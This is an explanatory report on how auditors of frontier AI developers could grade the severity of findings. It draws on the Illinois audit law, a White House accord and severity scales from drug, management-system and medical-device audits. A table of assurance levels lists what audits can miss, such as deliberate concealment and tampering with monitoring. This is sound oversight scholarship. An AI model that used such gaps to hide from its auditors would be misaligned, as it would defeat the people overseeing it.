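# Grading the Severity of AI Audit Findings and Setting Their Consequences

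## What an AI audit finding is and who audits AI developers

In an AI audit, an auditor compares what an AI developer has done, or how its systems behave, with a stated requirement and reports where the two differ. The method comes from accounting and industrial inspection, where people have argued for decades about how to grade what inspectors find. It is nearly new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring such audits, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

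### The basic terms, through one skipped test

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will manage the gravest risks from its models. In it, the company promises that before employees use a new model in their own work, the safety team will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks unaided. In March the company gives a new model to its engineers before anyone has run the test.

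The promise is the *criterion*, meaning the law, standard or company commitment against which an auditor compares what happened. *Evidence* is whatever lets the auditor establish what happened, which here would be the access logs for the day engineers first used the model, the safety team's test records, and an interview with the manager who approved the handover. The *finding* is the auditor's recorded conclusion, based on that evidence, that practice departed from the criterion. A usable finding is short and checkable. In this case, the auditor could write that the framework requires the test before internal use, that internal use began on 3 March, and that no test result exists.

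The *severity grade* rates how serious this one finding is, which that sentence does not do. The *overall result* is the single verdict on the whole audit, such as pass, conditional pass, fail or no opinion. Auditors give no opinion when they could not see enough to judge. A *certificate* is the document that a certifying body issues after a favorable overall result, usually for a fixed term. Each step leaves out detail. A customer who sees only the certificate knows that somebody judged the whole acceptable, but would have to read the finding to learn which test is missing and since when.

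An auditor needs a criterion to turn a concern into a finding. If the framework had required the test only before public release, the same logs would not have supported a finding, however unwise the March handover was, though the auditor could still have recommended an earlier test. This reliance on criteria matters more for AI than for most audited industries because frontier developers write much of the text that auditors will check them against.

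### Audits and evaluations

A model evaluation measures what a model does, for example how many of a set of cyberattack tasks it completes. Evaluators can run one without a requirement to compare the model against, and the result is a number or a description.

Suppose an outside team runs the missing test in April and the model fails almost every task. That is good news about the model, but the finding stands because engineers used it for weeks while nobody knew how it would score. If the developer had instead run every promised test on time and the model had completed most of the attacks, the result would be alarming, but the auditor would have no finding unless the framework set a threshold and prescribed what the company must do above it. With such a rule, the auditor could use the score as evidence and check whether the company took the prescribed steps.

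Researchers often use "audit" for both evaluations and formal audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about "system integration" audits, which examine how a model works with other components, users and AI systems. Fewer than 5% of the 58, so two papers at most, cite an established standard or certification. Yet about twenty produce pass/fail or similar categorical outcomes, so nearly all of those verdicts must rest on other criteria, often ones proposed in the same paper. The papers describe more than 28 approaches to 33 different qualities, and a pass in one has no clear relation to a pass in another. Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing, and that the two are not equivalent.

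Their result covers only a small part of the field. They searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and excluded standards documents from ISO and IEEE, the two main international standards bodies. Nearly two-thirds of the papers conceptualize or propose an approach rather than apply an existing one. The 5% figure is good evidence that researchers on this kind of audit had not agreed on common criteria, but weak evidence about what commercial auditors do in late 2026.

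### Evaluators and certifiers already at work

Among outsiders, evaluators have the most experience at frontier developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute have both tested frontier models before release, with access the developers granted. Developers also employ their own evaluators. Evaluators who work inside a company, or on terms it sets, can reach models and records that nobody else can, but they give up some independence. Nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach, and they suspect that access explains much of this. They also describe an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in which outside researchers worked with the company and examined only one product because they could not get access to the other tools.

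An evaluator working on site at the imaginary developer might well be the first person to notice that the cyberattack test never ran. Whether that observation becomes a finding depends on what the evaluator was hired to do. An evaluator hired to measure the model's abilities is not responsible for checking whether the company follows its framework.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to an audit in the strict sense. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. A certification body audits the organization against those requirements and records each failure to meet one as a *nonconformity*. Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the management system, not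 how dangerous any model is. An ISO auditor who came across the skipped test could treat it as a sign that the company does not follow its own procedures. But management-system auditors check only a sample of records, which might not include the record of that test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside party then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

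The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), describes the outside party as an "independent external auditor or evaluator", treating the two jobs as interchangeable. That party must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is an audit question with the company's own intention as the criterion. The events of March would therefore yield a clear finding only if the imaginary developer had designed a control to stop untested models from reaching engineers, since otherwise nothing would have failed to operate as intended.

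The companies later agreed to dates for these steps. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, they agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they need as criteria for findings exist. Monitoring model safety also differs from assessing whether controls operate as intended, so an auditor hired to monitor safety could spend the year running evaluations and never examine the approval records.

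Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the September announcement. The four layers commit the companies to fixing problems without ranking them, so the same commitment covers a missing signature and a missing cyberattack test. Some of these terms may become stricter. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the signatories wrote that turning the steps into law might make sense over time.

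### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the firmest of these arrangements but the last to take effect. It requires certain developers to retain an independent auditor every year, much as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of the largest online platforms. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

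From 2028 such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply turns the company's promises into legal criteria. If the imaginary developer skipped its test in March 2028, it would break state law as well as its own promise, and would face a civil penalty. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the review before a company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the risks of internal use. For most of these subjects, the developer sets its own standard of care and need only describe its approach. A company that promises fewer tests therefore gives its auditor fewer chances to record a finding, although the public and the attorney general can see how little it promised.

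A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the version on its website may be out of date for up to a month. An auditor investigating the events of 3 March has to establish which version was in force that day before deciding whether anyone departed from it.

To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from tying payment to the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the Act, unlike some other laws, creates no register of approved auditors. The developer must grant access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but it may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents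 on its premises. Such limits lower the *assurance level*, the confidence that an audit's access and methods allow in its conclusions, whatever those conclusions are.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains the framework and audit duties;
- where there are any, a description of "material deviations" from that section, with an explanation of each deviation, its rationale and any recommendations for better compliance;
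- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has designated senior people to run them and given them real authority;
- the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the personnel involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them, and the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

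The Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the audit itself and truthful statements about risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's client note, and Levi and colleagues both describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A late incident report would enter the audit only indirectly, if the developer's framework, which must describe how the company responds to incidents, had promised to meet the deadline.

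### What "material" leaves to the auditor

The Illinois Act defines fifteen terms, including "person" and "property", but not "material" or "substantially complied". It has no severity scale, and none of its operative sections directs the state agency to write one. The penalty clause ties the size of a fine to the "severity of the violation" but does not define severity.

The auditor must therefore make two decisions without guidance. The first is whether a given deviation is material, which amounts to a severity scale with two levels. This decision also affects what gets reported, because the Act does not require the report to describe a deviation that the auditor considers immaterial. The second is whether the developer has substantially complied overall. How the two decisions relate is unclear. Levi and colleagues read the Act as requiring an explanation of deviations when the developer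 has not substantially complied. The text requires one for any material deviation, whatever the overall result, so an auditor could report several material deviations and still find substantial compliance.

Two competent auditors could both read the Act correctly and still disagree about whether the skipped test was material. One might call the lapse immaterial and leave it out of the report because the developer ran every other promised test that year and the model later scored low on this one. The other might call it material and describe it in a public report because internal use of an untested model is one of the risks that the Act requires the framework to address.

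The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and financial auditors treat an error as material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. They often start from a percentage of profit or revenue. A missing safety test has no such base figure, and it is not obvious whether the decisions that count should be those of the attorney general, a customer or the people living with the risk. An auditor might call a deviation material if it appreciably raises the chance of the harm described in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. That seems the most defensible reading, but it requires a probability estimate that few people could make with confidence, and the Act also applies the word "material" to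 mere changes in a framework's text. The state agency may recommend amendments in its annual reports, the first due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

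## Choosing the severity levels

The Illinois Act has no severity scale, so auditors working under it will have to supply one. Inspectors in other industries have long used such scales, but they differ in what they grade and how many levels they use. The US drug regulator grades a whole inspection, European drug inspectors grade each finding, and auditors of management systems use only two levels. Each scale also rests on a view of what makes a lapse serious, and an AI auditor who borrows its labels adopts that view.

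### One grade for the whole inspection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects firms that make or store food, drugs, medical devices and other products. An investigator who sees conditions that may break the law lists them on a Form 483, which they give to the firm's managers and discuss with them at the end of the visit. Investigators leave out anything whose significance they doubt or cannot yet judge, and the FDA decides later whether the listed conditions are violations. The individual observations have no severity grades, and ECA Academy's *A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?* contrasts this with European practice.

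FDA instead puts the inspection into one of three classes. FDA's *FMD 86* (2022), a directive for field staff, defines them roughly as follows:

- **No Action Indicated:** the investigator found no objectionable conditions, or found some that were too insignificant to justify further action.
- **Voluntary Action Indicated:** the investigator documented objectionable conditions, but they fall short of the threshold for a warning letter or for administrative or court action. The firm decides whether and how to correct them.
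- **Official Action Indicated:** the conditions are bad enough that staff should recommend regulatory action.

Assigning the final class can take weeks. The investigator writes a report, and a supervisor reviews the report and the evidence. After a routine inspection, the supervisor can usually close the case as No Action or Voluntary Action. Any case that might justify enforcement goes to a compliance officer, who normally enters the final class within five working days after the agency acts or decides not to.

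Meanwhile, FDA encourages the firm to respond within 15 days with a plan for corrections and supporting documents, according to its *Inspection Classification Database*. The final class depends partly on that response and on any corrections the firm has made or proposed, according to FDA's *Inspection classifications*. For routine inspections of drug plants, The FDA Group's *More OMQ Letters After FDA Inspections?* (2026), a consultancy newsletter, gives a timetable of 45 days for the initial class and 90 for the final one. Reviewers can downgrade an initial Official Action between those two dates.

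Two plants in the same condition on the day of the visit can therefore end up in different classes because one responded better. That makes sense if the aim is to decide what the agency should do next, but it makes the class a poor record of how bad conditions were. Suppose an AI auditor applied FDA's method to the cyberattack test that the imaginary developer skipped in March. A company that admitted the lapse, ran the test and changed its handover procedure within two weeks might get Voluntary Action. One that disputed the finding might get Official Action, even though engineers at both companies had used an untested model for the same number of days.

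FDA's classes describe the agency's response. If the agency sends a Warning Letter, the final class must be Official Action, and if it sends only an Untitled Letter, the class must be Voluntary Action. It is useful for readers to know what the agency decided, but the yearly totals can shift because enforcement policy changed, even if conditions at the plants did not. The approach also suits a regulator better than a hired auditor. An auditor in Illinois has no enforcement powers, so a class defined this way would be a guess about what the state will do.

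An inspection may cover several project areas, such as drug quality and blood products. FDA classifies each area separately and gives the whole inspection the worst of those classifications. In its performance reporting, FDA counts both No Action and Voluntary Action as "in compliance".

A buyer or a minister can use a single grade without reading the report. But a Voluntary Action may rest on one sloppy logbook or on a dozen observations that fell just short of a Warning Letter. Even when the grade is No Action, the investigator may have found problems. The directive allows for insignificant conditions under that grade, and investigators may also raise what FDA (2024) calls "discussion items", which could become observations at a later visit if the firm ignores them.

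### How often FDA uses each class

FDA publishes final classes on a dashboard that it updates weekly. RegDataLab, a data service, compiled the counts below from the dashboard as it stood on 16 November 2026. The last column is calculated from those counts. US federal fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

| Fiscal year | Total | No Action | Voluntary Action | Official Action | Official Action share |
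|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14,628 | 9,138 | 4,920 | 570 | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 17,580 | 10,699 | 6,180 | 701 | 4.0% |
| 2011 | 20,094 | 12,222 | 7,010 | 862 | 4.3% |
| 2012 | 19,959 | 12,701 | 6,413 | 845 | 4.2% |
| 2013 | 17,432 | 11,162 | 5,401 | 869 | 5.0% |
| 2014 | 16,629 | 10,360 | 5,509 | 760 | 4.6% |
| 2015 | 16,673 | 10,461 | 5,432 | 780 | 4.7% |
| 2016 | 17,146 | 11,186 | 5,340 | 620 | 3.6% |
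| 2017 | 17,882 | 11,881 | 5,404 | 597 | 3.3% |
| 2018 | 17,900 | 11,866 | 5,601 | 433 | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 16,357 | 10,604 | 5,253 | 500 | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 7,980 | 4,855 | 2,845 | 280 | 3.5% |
| 2021 | 6,895 | 4,101 | 2,445 | 349 | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 12,025 | 7,870 | 3,676 | 479 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 14,531 | 9,695 | 4,380 | 456 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 13,823 | 9,283 | 4,020 | 520 | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 15,780 | 10,554 | 4,622 | 604 | 3.8% |
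| 2026 | 14,878 | 10,691 | 3,851 | 336 | 2.3% |

Over the whole period, roughly 64% of the entries are No Action, 32% Voluntary Action and just under 4% Official Action. Official Action, the worst class, peaked at 5.1% in fiscal 2021, when FDA did the fewest inspections of any year in the period and may have reserved its visits for the sites that worried it most.

FDA's *Inspections* dashboard includes only final classifications, so it leaves out inspections that await a final enforcement decision. Those are the inspections most likely to end in Official Action, so a recent year's worst results are usually added last. Fiscal 2026 has the lowest share of Official Action in the table, but for this reason that is not evidence that plants improved. The effect is most extreme in the first entries for fiscal 2027, with 2 Official Actions out of 356.

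Some evidence suggests that FDA inspection records for recent years are still being added. Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*, a law firm's note from December 2025, counted 694 more inspections in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. RegDataLab's compilation eleven months later showed a difference of 1,957. The two may have counted different units, so this evidence is weak.

The table probably counts project areas, although RegDataLab labels its entries inspections. Its counts by project area add up to the same total as its counts of inspections, 278,548, which would be odd if one inspection could appear under several areas. An inspection takes the class of its worst area, so the share of whole inspections that end in Official Action may be somewhat higher than the last column shows.

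More than half of the entries concern food and cosmetics, and Delta Air Lines has more than any other company, so the overall shares are a poor guide to any one industry. In FDA's fiscal 2024 review of drug quality, 98% of results in Europe were No Action or Voluntary Action, compared with 87% in India, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA also warns against using its database to compile official data, because the database omits some inspections, including state and pre-approval inspections.

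### A grade for each finding

European drug inspectors grade deficiencies one at a time against good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines. The template for their reports, the European Commission's *GMP inspection report* (2024), has three grades:

- **Critical:** the deficiency has led to a product that harms a patient, or creates a significant risk of one. The same grade applies where a veterinary product could leave a harmful residue in an animal raised for food.
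- **Major:** the deficiency is not critical, but it has led or may lead to a product that breaches its marketing authorization, or it shows a major departure from good practice or from the plant's licence. Failures in the procedures for releasing batches also belong here, and several lesser deficiencies can together amount to a major one.
- **Other:** the deficiency is a departure from good practice that the inspector cannot class as critical or major.

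Inspectors must list every deficiency, even one that the manufacturer fixed on the spot, and state separately whether the manufacturer operates in general compliance. They can still conclude that it does if it has agreed to a credible plan to correct the deficiencies and there is no immediate threat to public health.

Regulators outside Europe use the same grades. Health Canada's *Risk classification guide for drug good manufacturing practices observations (GUI-0023)* numbers them Risk 1, 2 and 3. PIC/S (2019), a cooperation scheme for drug inspectorates, adopted them in guidance meant to make grading consistent. Consistent grades let inspectorates understand each other's reports and follow trends across countries. FDA's class for a whole inspection does not record how serious each observation was, so it cannot support these comparisons.

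Grading each finding does create more judgments to get wrong. PIC/S also acknowledges that how inspectors write up and group deficiencies can affect the grade. An AI auditor could record the events of March as a single finding that engineers used an untested model. Or the auditor could record three findings, each of which looks less serious on its own: the missing test, the missing approval, and the access system that let engineers in anyway.

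The European arrangement still seems better for frontier audits. The Illinois report already has to include a separate explanation of each material deviation, and readers would learn almost nothing about which safeguard failed from a single class for a company the size of Google.

### How many levels

Auditors who certify management systems, including AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, grade nonconformities as major or minor. A nonconformity is major if it "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results" and minor if it does not, according to the definition reproduced in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016). Auditors can class nonconformities as major if there is serious doubt about whether the company controls its processes, or if several minor ones about the same requirement together point to a systemic failure.

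The argument for using only two severity levels is that each has a different consequence. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it need only accept the client's plan to correct it. Every extra level adds a boundary for auditors to disagree about, and probably doesn't help readers unless it changes how a finding is handled.

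The line between major and minor nonconformities has still caused trouble. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* records a complaint from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, which checks the work of certifiers. A company's management review had left out two required topics. The certifier graded this as minor because the quality department was dealing with both topics elsewhere. The company changed its template, promised to use it the following year and received its certificate. RvA objected that the certifier had issued the certificate even though its own audit had shown that the company did not meet every requirement. RvA also argued that the lapse would have counted as major under the 2011 version of the rules.

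RvA wanted certifiers to verify that any failure to meet the standard had been fixed before closing the finding. A certificate would then mean what many buyers probably assume it means. But every nonconformity is by definition a failure to meet a requirement, so the change would leave very little for the minor grade to cover.

Certifiers often add their own lower levels, such as an "observation" for something that could become a nonconformity later, and an "opportunity for improvement". European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) allows the extra labels if the audit team can tell them apart, but the standard forbids recording a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement. Without this rule, an auditor could spare a client by recording a nonconformity at a level that requires no action.

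Some AI scales do the opposite. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives each test result a severity from 0 to 5 and each type of risk a grade from A to E, based on its worst result. A separate label records whether the problem is isolated, focal or systemic. The worked example uses published figures for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model that revealed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the attack grew stronger. Numerical thresholds convert those rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5.

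Six levels can work when the auditor has a rate to divide into ranges, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their thresholds a first-pass calibration. If nobody ran a test, there is no rate, and an auditor choosing between a 3 and a 4 would be guessing. The separate label for spread is easier to adopt because it lets an auditor record that a lapse was widespread without calling it severe.

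For findings about a company's conduct, three severity levels seem to be the most that auditors could currently defend. The third is worth having only if the top level triggers a consequence that the middle one does not, such as a halt to internal use of the model.

### Harm done, harm possible or a failing system

Under the European definition, a plant has a critical deficiency if it has made a harmful product or runs a significant risk of making one. Harm that has already happened is easier to prove than risk, but if it were the only criterion, the grade would depend on luck. The imaginary developer would get the lowest grade for skipping its test, because its model turned out in April to be poor at cyberattacks and nobody was harmed. A company that skipped the same test on a more capable model might get the highest grade, although its managers had behaved no differently. Auditors also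 should not wait to observe the harms that worry legislators most.

Grading findings by the harm they could cause means auditors don't have to wait for harm to occur. For example, PIC/S lists a sterile-product maker's failure to validate its sterilization process as a critical deficiency, whether or not any patient has fallen ill. Context can change the grade. Failure to validate other critical processes is usually major, but it can be critical for a potent drug taken in tiny doses.

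Drug inspectors can grade this way because they know fairly well what unsterile injections do to people. AI auditors have no comparable record linking missing tests to injuries. They also have to decide which date's information to use when judging a risk, and the scale should specify this in advance. For the skipped test, it is fairer to use what was known on 3 March, when the engineers got access and nobody knew how the model would score. Using the April score would reward the company for information it did not have when it took the risk.

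Under the ISO definition, severity depends instead on how well the company's management system works. If one manager forgot one test and the company's own checks caught the lapse within days, the nonconformity is probably minor. If nothing in the company's process could have stopped the handover, it is probably major, since the same thing could happen with the next model. This definition suits audits of company conduct because examining a control is easier for an auditor than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

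The weak point is the phrase "intended results". In the exchange about RvA's complaint, a commenter noted that intended results can differ even between organizations of similar size in the same sector, depending on what each wants from the standard. A frontier developer with modest aims for its safety process would be harder to cite for a major nonconformity. A single dangerous lapse in an otherwise sound system could also be graded as minor.

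One remedy is to let either ground raise the grade. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) does this for ISO/IEC 42001 audits of robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act physically. It raises the grade of an unmet requirement if the failure is systemic, if the physical impact could be high, or if the practice is critical to safety or security. The paper also shows that a conformity grade leaves out how mature a practice is. In its invented audit of an autonomous fleet, 89.9% of the items conformed, but only about a third of those reached the paper's "High-assurance" category for maturity. The share ranged from 22% to 46% depending on the definition used. Because the audit is invented, these figures are not evidence about real companies, but the same gap can arise in any audit that checks only whether the company meets a requirement.

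PIC/S also classes a deficiency as critical if the manufacturer has committed fraud or has misrepresented or falsified products or data, a ground that the Commission's template lacks. AI auditors should adopt this rule. Most of what they see comes from the developer, so one forged record casts doubt on all the others. If somebody at the imaginary company had backdated a test result to February, the forgery should get the top grade even if the skipped test would not.

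### Severity, confidence and assurance

A finding's severity is separate from the auditor's confidence in it. Suppose the access logs show engineers using the model on 3 March, but the safety team insists that it ran the test and lost the file. The team's claim makes the auditor less confident that the lapse happened, but if it did happen, it is just as serious.

The European scale mixes severity with confidence. An inspector may grade a deficiency as "other" because it is minor, or because there is too little information to class it as critical or major, so readers cannot tell which deficiencies are minor and which might be serious. FDA's practice of leaving observations of unknown significance off the Form 483 has a similar effect. It would be clearer to grade each finding as if it were true, state the confidence separately, and name the evidence that would confirm or refute it.

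The assurance level describes the audit as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditors can use | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Access to the model through an API, statements by the company, a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
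| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, decision records, safety documents, interviews across several functions | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision, extensive monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
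| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. A high AAL therefore does not mean that the developer did well. The level does not change how serious a finding is either, so an auditor at AAL-1 who happens to see proof of the skipped test should grade the finding the same as an auditor at AAL-3 would.

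The assurance level matters most when the auditor finds nothing. At AAL-1 the auditor would probably never see the access logs, so a clean report would be no evidence that the company ran its tests on time. At AAL-2 the auditor could check whether the company followed its release gate, but only for the launches in the sample. Brundage and colleagues give a similar finding as one of their example conclusions for that level.

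They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if investment followed. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A buyer comparing two clean reports should first check the level of each audit.

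### A scale for human understanding

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a scale designed for frontier developers from the start. AI now writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the authors worry that staff approve work they do not understand. In a comprehension audit, an auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and questions the people responsible for it. They have to answer without having an AI system analyze the work or write their replies. The auditor then gives one of three grades:

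- **Pass:** for any question about the design, the behavior of the code or the process, at least one contributor can answer adequately. For the findings and the analysis of results, at least one can show that they gave them due consideration.
- **Conditional pass:** understanding fails in a noncritical component or area, and the team has to improve it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the contributors show a significant lack of understanding of important concepts, or a general pattern of weak understanding in an important component. One critical gap is enough.

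Each grade covers one piece of work, which is broader than a single finding and much narrower than a company. The grade does not depend on harm. Code that works perfectly still fails if no responsible person can explain it. This makes the scale a strict version of the ISO approach, with human understanding as the control that has to work. As with FDA's No Action grade, work can pass with small gaps, which the auditor addresses through optional recommendations.

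The line between the lower two grades depends on the words "critical" and "important", and the criteria leave both to the auditor's judgment. An auditor under the Illinois Act has the same difficulty with "material". Listing the critical components before the audit would help, but Bodkin and colleagues want developers to set out in their own safety frameworks which failures are more severe, so the developer being audited might end up writing the list.

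They handle missing information better than the drug inspectors do. If the meeting does not take place by the deadline, the audit goes into a separate state, "Unable to Assess", and the work faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting happens. A team therefore gains nothing by stalling the auditor. The European scale, by contrast, can put a deficiency in the lowest grade simply because the inspector knows too little about it.

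## Grading a single finding step by step

An auditor who has a severity scale still has to decide where on it a finding belongs. Regulators of medical devices, nursing homes and nuclear plants have each written a rule for this. Device auditors add up points, nursing-home inspectors look up a letter on a grid, and nuclear inspectors estimate how much a failure raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. AI auditors could adapt the first two rules, but they cannot yet copy the third because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of a rare catastrophe caused by an AI model.

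### Six steps

Whatever rule auditors use, they should write down the facts before choosing the grade. Otherwise it is easy to start from a feeling that a lapse is serious and look for reasons afterwards. For the cyberattack test that the imaginary developer skipped in March, the steps might go like this:

1. State the criterion, with its version and date. The framework in force on 3 March required the test before employees used the model.
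2. State the evidence and how confident it makes you. Access logs show engineers using the model on 3 March, and the safety team has no test record.
3. Describe the harm that the requirement exists to prevent, using what people knew at the time. Nobody knew whether the model could break into computer systems, and it was running inside the company's network.
4. Establish how widespread the failure is. One missed test in four launches is different from four in four. If you checked only one launch, record that too.
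5. List the other safeguards that were working, with evidence for each. Session monitoring counts if its logs cover 3 March, but a description of it in a policy document does not.
6. Apply a grading rule that you fixed before the audit, and record the reasoning so that another auditor could repeat it.

Device auditors have detailed instructions for the first two steps, some of which would help in AI audits. An auditor should normally combine several instances of the same failure into one finding, which makes it harder to inflate or dilute a report by splitting findings. When a failure breaks more than one requirement, MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) directs the auditor to cite the one that gives the highest grade, and to prefer a requirement to do something over a requirement to document it.

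### The medical-device formula

The points rule comes from *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), by the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a voluntary group of medical device regulators and companies. The group wanted regulators in different countries to be able to use each other's audit results, and thought the usual split into major and minor nonconformities was too coarse for that. Its system grades each nonconformity from 1 to 5.

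The auditor first decides whether the failure has a direct or an indirect influence on the safety and performance of the device. This depends mostly on which clause of ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, the company failed to meet. Clauses 4.1 to 6.3 cover matters such as documents, management and staff training. They count as indirect and start at 1. Clauses 6.4 to 8.5 include design, purchasing, production and corrective action, and they count as direct and start at 3. The auditor then adds one point for each of these that applies:

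- a recent audit recorded a failure under the same sub-clause;
- the company has no documented procedure for the requirement;
- the failure led the company to release a nonconforming device, meaning one that does not meet its requirements.

In symbols, with *b* for the starting value of 1 or 3, and *r*, *p* and *d* each worth 0 or 1 for the repeat, the missing procedure and the released device:

grade = min(5, *b* + *r* + *p* + *d*)

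The largest possible sum is 6, which the auditor records as 5. GHTF reasoned that a finding graded 5 already warrants intervention, so a separate grade of 6 would add nothing. Unlike an FDA inspection class, the grade does not depend on how well the company responds, and only a formal appeal can change it.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which a single audit serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, uses the formula with some changes. Since at least 2021, the missing-procedure point has applied only if the company lacks the document and also fails to do what the requirement demands. The point does not apply to a company whose procedure covers the topic in too little detail. A repeat is now a failure that an audit recorded within the previous three years, whereas GHTF looked back over the last two audits that had covered the same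 sub-clause. MDSAP also treats the file describing each device as direct and internal audits as indirect, the reverse of the 2012 rule.

Some of these changes answer complaints from users. *Workshop* (Winter, 2018), a set of FDA slides for a session with manufacturers, auditors and regulators, reported that people liked the formula's transparency, consistency and predictability. But auditors disagreed about whether a thin procedure counted as an absent one, and whether they needed proof that a nonconforming device had reached the market or only a suspicion. Two failures under the same sub-clause could also count as a repeat even if their causes were unrelated. The 2021 guidance settles the question about thin procedures but leaves the other two issues largely open.

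The formula seems unchanged in the program's latest revision. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026) describes a new audit approach issued on 2 February 2026, the day FDA's new quality regulation took effect. Chen's *MDSAP in 2026* (2026), a consultant's guide from July, still gives the same points, including the combined test for a missing procedure. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) also still lists the 2012 document among the final documents on its *GHTF Study Group 3* page.

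The 16 possible combinations of answers produce one grade of 1, three grades of 2, and four each of grades 3, 4 and 5. A 3 can therefore mean either a first failure in sterilization or a repeated training failure at a company with no training procedure. Readers need the four separate answers as well as the grade, and MDSAP's form records them.

A worse problem for AI is that the formula doesn't measure how bad the harm could be. A finding of skipped design validation starts at 3 whether the company makes pacemakers or tongue depressors. An AI auditor who used the formula unchanged could give the same grade to a missing test for cyberattacks and a missing test for rude replies.

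### Three findings at an AI developer

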